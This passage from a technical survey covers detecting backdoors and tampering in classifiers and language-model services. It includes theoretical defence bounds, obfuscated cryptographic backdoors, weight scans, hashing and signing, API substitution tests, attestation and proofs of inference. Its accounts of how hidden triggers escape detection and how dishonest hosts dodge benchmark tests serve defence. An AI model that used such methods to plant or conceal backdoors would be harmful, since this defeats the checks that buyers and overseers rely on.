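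The problem can be modeled as a game between an attacker and a defender, using classifiers with two labels. The attacker chooses a data distribution and an original classifier from a known class. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker has to find another classifier in the same class that gives the trigger a different label but disagrees with the original on at most a small fraction p of inputs. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the changed classifier with the trigger, and has to decide which pair it was given. The defender can read the whole classifier but has no clean copy for comparison.

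The outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, because lines can separate some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen. For flat boundaries in a space of 128 features, it is 129. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can almost always win if p is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If p is much larger than that, in the worst case the defender can do no better than guess.

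The defender draws fewer than 1/p random inputs, labels them with the suspect classifier and trains a new classifier on them. A sample this small probably misses the trigger region, so the new classifier should predict the original label for the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspect classifier's answer, the input is probably a trigger. For flat boundaries with 128 features and p = 0.000001, each vote uses about 200,000 unlabelled inputs, and with enough votes the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time.

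A smaller change is therefore easier to defend against, even though it is harder to find by held-out testing, because a very small exception is unusual in a simple class of classifiers. Large neural networks are not simple in this sense. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 million, the same calculation guarantees a 99% win rate only if p is below about 7 in 100 billion.

The guarantee requires the trigger to be chosen at random. Suppose that each classifier in the class marks exactly one input with label 1, and that the attacker can choose both the original and the changed classifier after seeing the trigger. They can choose an original that marks the trigger and a changed version that marks some other random input. Whether the classifier is clean or tampered with, the defender then receives a classifier that marks one random input, along with a different random input, and cannot tell the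 two cases apart. Real attackers often choose their own triggers, and the guarantee doesn't cover those cases. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) proves a similar result about VC dimension when the attacker chooses the inputs but has less control in other respects.

The answer changes again when computing time is limited. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the same voting method gives an efficient defence. But for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attacker takes a circuit whose outputs look random, flips the output on one input and obfuscates the modified circuit. The flipped output doesn't stand out because the others look random too.

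An attacker who works through poisoned data is also limited by what the model can learn. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers influences training only through the labels. If training can install the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and reconstruct it. In tests on four language models, an attack that used a simple secret succeeded about as often as the defender recovered the rule. When the secret was too hard to learn, both the attack and the recovery failed. The cryptographic constructions avoid this limit because they act on the weights or the random numbers.

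This result is about reconstructing a rule from examples of triggers, which a defender might get after an attack has come to light. It doesn't show how a buyer who has never seen a trigger could discover that there is a rule. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows that a learner can do without such examples if they know what kinds of change the attacker could make to inputs and a related VC dimension is finite. With enough training data, the learner either obtains a classifier that resists those changes or correctly rejects the data as corrupted. But the learner has to train the model themselves, so this doesn't apply to a buyer who receives a model that somebody else has trained.

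A defender can sometimes examine how the model reaches its answer instead of using learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives the label at the end of the path. If all inputs are equally likely and each question concerns a different bit, only 1 input in 2ᵏ reaches a given endpoint after k questions. A change that affects very few inputs therefore needs a long path. Christiano and colleagues use this in a defence that only counts the questions on an input's path.

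If each tree has 1,000 endpoints and the change affects at most one input in 2³⁰ (about one in a billion), the numbers of questions the trigger takes in the original and changed trees must add up to at least 30. A random input takes 15 or more questions at most 3% of the time, because 1,000/2¹⁵ is about 0.03. The trigger therefore almost always takes fewer than 15 questions in the original tree, and so more than 15 in the changed one. A defender can run the tree once, reject any input that takes 15 or more questions, and be right at least 97% of the time.

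Neural networks have no such simple measure. The closest equivalent would be to look for parts that behave unusually on the trigger, but a tamperer may be able to rewrite the model so that no part does. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, whose output differs from a clean formula's on exactly one input, the trigger. Every part of the formula receives each possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger produces no rare combination. If the defender first rewrites the formula in a more revealing form, one part becomes active on the trigger and almost never otherwise.

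## Checking supplied and deployed models

The buyer with 10,000 held-out pictures may have the model's weights, or may only be able to send pictures to a host. The buyer also may or may not have a trusted original to compare the model with. Each of these four combinations allows a different check.

| What the buyer has | Main check | Cost | Does the cost grow with dimension? | What a pass establishes |
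|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and a trusted original | Compare file hashes | One pass over each file | No | The files are identical |
| Weights only | Weight scans and trigger searches | Computing time, clean models or pictures | It depends on the method, and some changes defeat every efficient test | The model has none of the traces the method looks for |
| Query access and the original's outputs | Compare answers | 10,000 queries | Only because a higher dimension allows a smaller p | p is below 0.0003 for similar pictures, with 95% confidence |
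| Query access only | Measure accuracy | 10,000 queries and labels | Same as above | Accuracy has probably not fallen by more than about one percentage point |

### Weights and a trusted original

A buyer who has both the supplied and deployed model files can compare their SHA-256 hashes instead of running test images. If the files differ at all, the hashes have no realistic chance of matching. An image classifier with 25 million weights takes up about 100 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can hash a file that size in about a second.

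The original's hash is enough to check a supplied copy, as long as the hash comes from somewhere the tamperer couldn't reach. Anyone who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it. A signature made under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification avoids this, because the tamperer doesn't have the developer's signing key. The buyer still has to know whose signature to expect, since a redistributor could tamper with a model and sign it with its own valid key. The signed list of files should also include every file that affects the answers, such as the list of class names, because swapping "ship" and "frog" there changes the output without changing any weights.

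A matching signature shows that the buyer has the files the developer signed, but not that those files were clean. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) showed that testing the software alone can also miss tampering that needs malicious hardware to take effect.

### Copies that the supplier has compressed

Compressing a model, for example by rounding 32-bit weights to 8 bits, changes its hash even if nobody has tampered with it. The simplest remedy is for the buyer to compress the signed original with the same program and settings the supplier used, then compare the hash of the result with that of the delivered file. This works only if the program produces exactly the same file every time.

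The alternative is formal equivalence checking, in which a program tries to prove that the two networks' scores differ by at most a tolerance ε on every input in a given set. If it fails, it may return an input on which they differ by more. The trigger probability doesn't matter, because a trigger region that random pictures would hit once in 10³⁰ tries violates the tolerance just as a large one does.

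Comparing two networks is hard because there are so many cases to check. Once we fix which ReLU neurons are active, each network is a linear function, and the largest difference between them is easy to find. But two networks with 128 ReLU neurons each have up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations of active and silent neurons. Checkers skip most of these by calculating the range of each neuron's weighted sum, because a neuron that stays active over the whole input set needs only one case. The problem is still coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every instance. In practice, checkers can handle small networks, and small input sets such as all slight variations of one picture, but they can't cover every picture that a large classifier might receive.

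The buyer could instead check only the layers after the feature vector, which makes the problem much smaller. But the checker may then return a feature vector that no picture produces, so the buyer would have to find out whether any real picture produces one close to it.

When Hoque and colleagues rounded weights to between 4 and 8 bits, about 21% of the labels on ordinary images changed, so a test that requires identical labels would reject models that had only been compressed. Allowing the scores to differ by up to ε would reject fewer of these models, but it would also miss any tampering that changes the scores by less than ε.

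### Weights only

A buyer who has no original model to compare against has to look for traces of tampering. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues measured the traces of ten attacks across four image collections and three network designs. They looked at how much the trigger alters the picture, how far the features of triggered pictures lie from those of ordinary ones, and whether the hidden behaviour depends on a few channels (groups of neurons that apply the same weights across the picture).

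| Attack family | Trace in inputs | Trace in features | Trace in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch or blended pattern | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Barely visible alteration | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Adaptive, built to blend in among ordinary features | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Clean-label, where poisoned pictures keep their correct labels | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Supply-chain, where the attacker controls training or edits the model | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

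No attack family was the hardest to detect in all three places, so a buyer who checks only one will miss some attacks that would show up in another.

The attack closest to targeted tampering is DFBA, which edits the weights directly and needs no training data. On CIFAR-10 its trigger worked every time, while accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 94.3%. DFBA uses a single channel in each layer, which made it stand out on two of the weight measures. It left a smaller trace on a third, which Tajalli and colleagues designed. DFBA's trigger is a patch that works on many pictures, so a change that acts on one feature vector might leave different traces.

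These results are of limited use to the buyer. The researchers knew the triggers and needed triggered pictures to measure most of the traces, and the buyer has no such pictures. The buyer can calculate from the weights alone how strongly each channel can influence later layers, but they would still need to know what an honestly trained network looks like, which is the problem described in the previous section.

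### Making hidden changes harder, or removing them unseen

Tyukin and colleagues trace the one-neuron change to over-parameterization, where a network has more neurons than its task requires. They propose protecting models through design measures such as narrower layers and pruning.

A narrower layer gives a trigger fewer directions to use. At γ = 0.9, the tamperer's guarantee runs out at 72 million tests with 20 usable dimensions and at 12,500 tests with 10. The tamperer can compensate by raising γ, but that takes a steeper neuron, which someone reading the weights may notice. Narrowing therefore works best together with a limit on the size of the weights. It may also reduce accuracy if the task needs the removed dimensions.

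Pruning deletes neurons that contribute little. A developer who prunes before release leaves fewer dispensable neurons for a tamperer to replace. A buyer can also prune after delivery by running the model on the 10,000 pictures and deleting every ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all of them. This removes an added neuron that was inactive on all the pictures, even if the buyer never identifies it.

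Pruning can't change any answers on those 10,000 pictures, because the deleted neurons contributed nothing to them, so the buyer can't use the same pictures to check whether pruning did harm. Some of the deleted neurons may have been legitimate and responded to rare pictures. The buyer needs fresh pictures to measure that loss. If 10,000 of them give the same answers before and after pruning, the rule of three limits the damage to 0.03% of similar pictures. A tamperer who expects pruning can make the neuron respond faintly to some ordinary pictures. That would alter a few scores slightly, which a buyer without the original's outputs can't notice.

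*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, takes removal without detection further, with proofs. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input, with arithmetic modulo a prime number. The user wants f(x) but suspects that x may be a trigger. They draw a random input r, ask the model about x + r and about r, and subtract the second answer from the first:

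f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x).

Each of the two inputs is uniformly random on its own. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, even when x itself is a trigger. Repeating this with fresh values of r and taking the most common answer removes almost all the remaining error. The user never learns whether the model contained a hidden change. The number of queries depends on how often the model is wrong and does not depend on dimension.

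The method depends on the structure of the correct answers, and the paper covers functions that are close to linear, close to polynomial or dominated by a few simple wave-like components. The buyer of an image classifier can't use the method, because a photograph's label has no such known relation to its pixels and the sum of a photograph and random noise is no longer a photograph.

### Query access

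If the host keeps the weights, a buyer who has the original model's recorded outputs can send the host the 10,000 test pictures and compare the answers. If every answer matches, the rule of three puts p below 0.0003, as it would for a local copy. This assumes that the host treats the test pictures like any others.

A dishonest host may not use the genuine model for every query. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes a provider that matches queries against known benchmarks and sends only the likely tests to the genuine model. Test queries are harder to recognise if the pictures are secret, and harder still if they are mixed into ordinary traffic. The host can also change the model the day after the test. Each later test should use new pictures, because the host has seen the old ones, and the buyer needs the original model's answers to the new pictures too.

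A buyer without the outputs can only measure accuracy. With 10,000 labelled pictures, the buyer can reliably detect a fall of about 1.1 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy, 36 times the bound of 0.03 percentage points from comparing answers.

### Tests of language-model services

Even when a tester has a copy of the original model, checking for identical outputs often fails for language models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to local copies of the same models, always choosing the most likely next token. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Most tests therefore compare the distribution of answers.

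*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the standard design. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference copy, then counts the positions where two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the reference agree at 10 positions on average, two from the service also agree at 10, and one from each agree at 9. The test statistic is 10 + 10 − 2 × 9 = 2, whereas it would be close to zero if the models were the same. To see how large it gets by chance, the tester repeatedly draws both samples from the reference.

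The main experiments used 250 answers of up to 50 tokens, about ten for each of 25 prompts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a typical change about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The changes included rounding the weights and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test was much less likely to detect 16-bit versions of the models. It almost always detected a swap for a different model, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them, with each audit costing a dollar or less.

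Partial substitution is harder to detect. When *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* replaced 20% of a model's answers with those of an 8-bit version, the same test did no better than chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that none of the methods it compared reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, even when every answer came from the 8-bit version.

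*API-TAIL* addresses a further difficulty, that honest providers also vary their settings. The method measures how unlikely each answer is under a local copy of the advertised model. It adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, such as a different temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks words), then counts the answers that are still very unlikely. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, its power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 experimental settings, and it wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. Two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, had zero power when calibrated to allow for the same honest variation. API-TAIL failed completely in one experimental setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model.

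*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes over time. It cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak and took weeks to detect. The method uses prompts on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. To find them, the tester sends each candidate prompt three times at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give different answers. If two tokens are exactly tied, both will appear in three tries with probability 3/4. Later, the tester sends the same prompts again, and if the answer is now always the same token, something has changed. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text, and the researchers ran it on 131 services.

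All these tests check for broad changes, and their results don't apply to a change with a tiny trigger region. At 10% substitution, 200 requests include about 20 substituted answers. If the trigger probability is one in a million, 200 requests have a 0.02% chance of including a trigger. Raising that chance to 95% would take 3 million requests, which would cost up to about $2,400 at API-TAIL's prices. Some buyers could afford that, but one strange answer among 3 million would go unnoticed among the odd answers that honest services also give.

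Tied prompts don't help detect a silent added neuron either. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a model's output on a tied prompt becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights, provided the change moves the tied scores relative to each other. Almost every random change does this, but adding a silent neuron leaves the scores tied, as it does in an image classifier.

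A pass is therefore weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, and warns that a pass doesn't certify faithful service because the test covers only the sampled answers.

### Attestation

A host can offer attestation, which lets a buyer make a check similar to a hash comparison on the host's computer. The processor runs the model in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. At launch, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

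The fingerprint must cover the weights, or the protected software must hash them and refuse to run any others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* adds that buyers need open serving software and a reliable source of model hashes, or they have nothing to compare the fingerprint with. With these in place, the check detects a one-neuron change as well as a complete swap, whatever the dimension. A pass shows that the host runs the stated model, but again not whether that model was clean.

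The running cost is a loss of speed, and measurements of it differ widely:

- On one of NVIDIA's H100 chips, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that a language model produced 15% fewer tokens per second when it handled one request at a time, but only 3% fewer with 64 requests at once.
- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured two models under steady load. Output fell by 15.0% and 17.5%. They give the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed, and those figures are the right ones for the extra computing time per token.
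- For the newer B200 chip, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report losses of about 1% to 3% in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. That was with carefully configured software, while standard configurations lost 30% to 40%.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured speed and assumed the security holds. The protection also varies between chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 graphics chip encrypts its traffic with the main processor, but not its own memory or its direct links to other graphics chips. The next generation encrypts both. On any chip, the buyer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware instead of the host.

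### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the host sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from that input. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

If the commitment is to the original model, a host that runs a tampered copy can't produce a valid proof for the tamperer's answer on the trigger. Unlike a test, this protects the buyer even if they never tried the trigger or anything near it, because the proof comes with the answer when somebody submits the trigger. The work of proving grows with the amount of computation, so a wider layer takes more work, but not exponentially more.

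Full proofs are slow to produce. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 6,270 seconds on a 64-thread server to prove one answer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 63 seconds to check it. At that rate, proving the answers for all 10,000 pictures would take about two years, and checking them would take about a week. The system also replaces the network's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 76.0%. The proof therefore applies to a close copy of the model, which may give different answers in borderline cases.

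Proving times for language models have been falling fast. ZKTorch took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) timed another system, zkLLM, at 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens on a model of that size. That excludes one-off setup and is still 341 times as long as running the model without a proof. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's per parameter and token, which works out to roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token for a model with 32 billion parameters. Some of that gain comes from a faster chip, and Sable doesn't yet keep the weights secret.

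Faster schemes check only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals only some of them. This takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on the same model, but it relies on weaker assumptions. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about 1% to the response time of a 13-billion-parameter model.

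*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves only k randomly chosen blocks of the computation. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, all k samples miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ, the same formula as for held-out pictures. Because a cheating host can try repeatedly, Song requires a miss probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁴ for each attempt. This takes 105 samples in each of three groups when σ = 0.5, and 691 when σ = 0.1.

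These samples are enough to catch a host that runs a smaller model, because nearly all the work is wrong. But with the default setting of σ = 0.5, the scheme accepts any response in which less than half of the work is wrong, and one hidden neuron accounts for only a tiny share of the work. Catching errors in a millionth of the work would take about 72 million samples per group. Song says the scheme doesn't protect against small tampering with outputs.

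### What official guidance asks for

The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent and detect attacks, including poisoning of training data and tampering with pre-trained components. The Act lets providers choose the thresholds and methods.

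In the United States, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the National Security Agency and partner agencies, is more specific, though it is only guidance. It recommends using digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each part of an AI system came from and that nobody has altered it. It also advises storing hashes of every release securely and inspecting models from outside sources in an isolated environment before using them.

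Neither document sets a minimum number of test inputs or a maximum acceptable trigger probability. A provider who sets a 95% accuracy threshold can meet it with a tampered model, since a hidden change with a trigger probability of 0.000001 lowers accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points.
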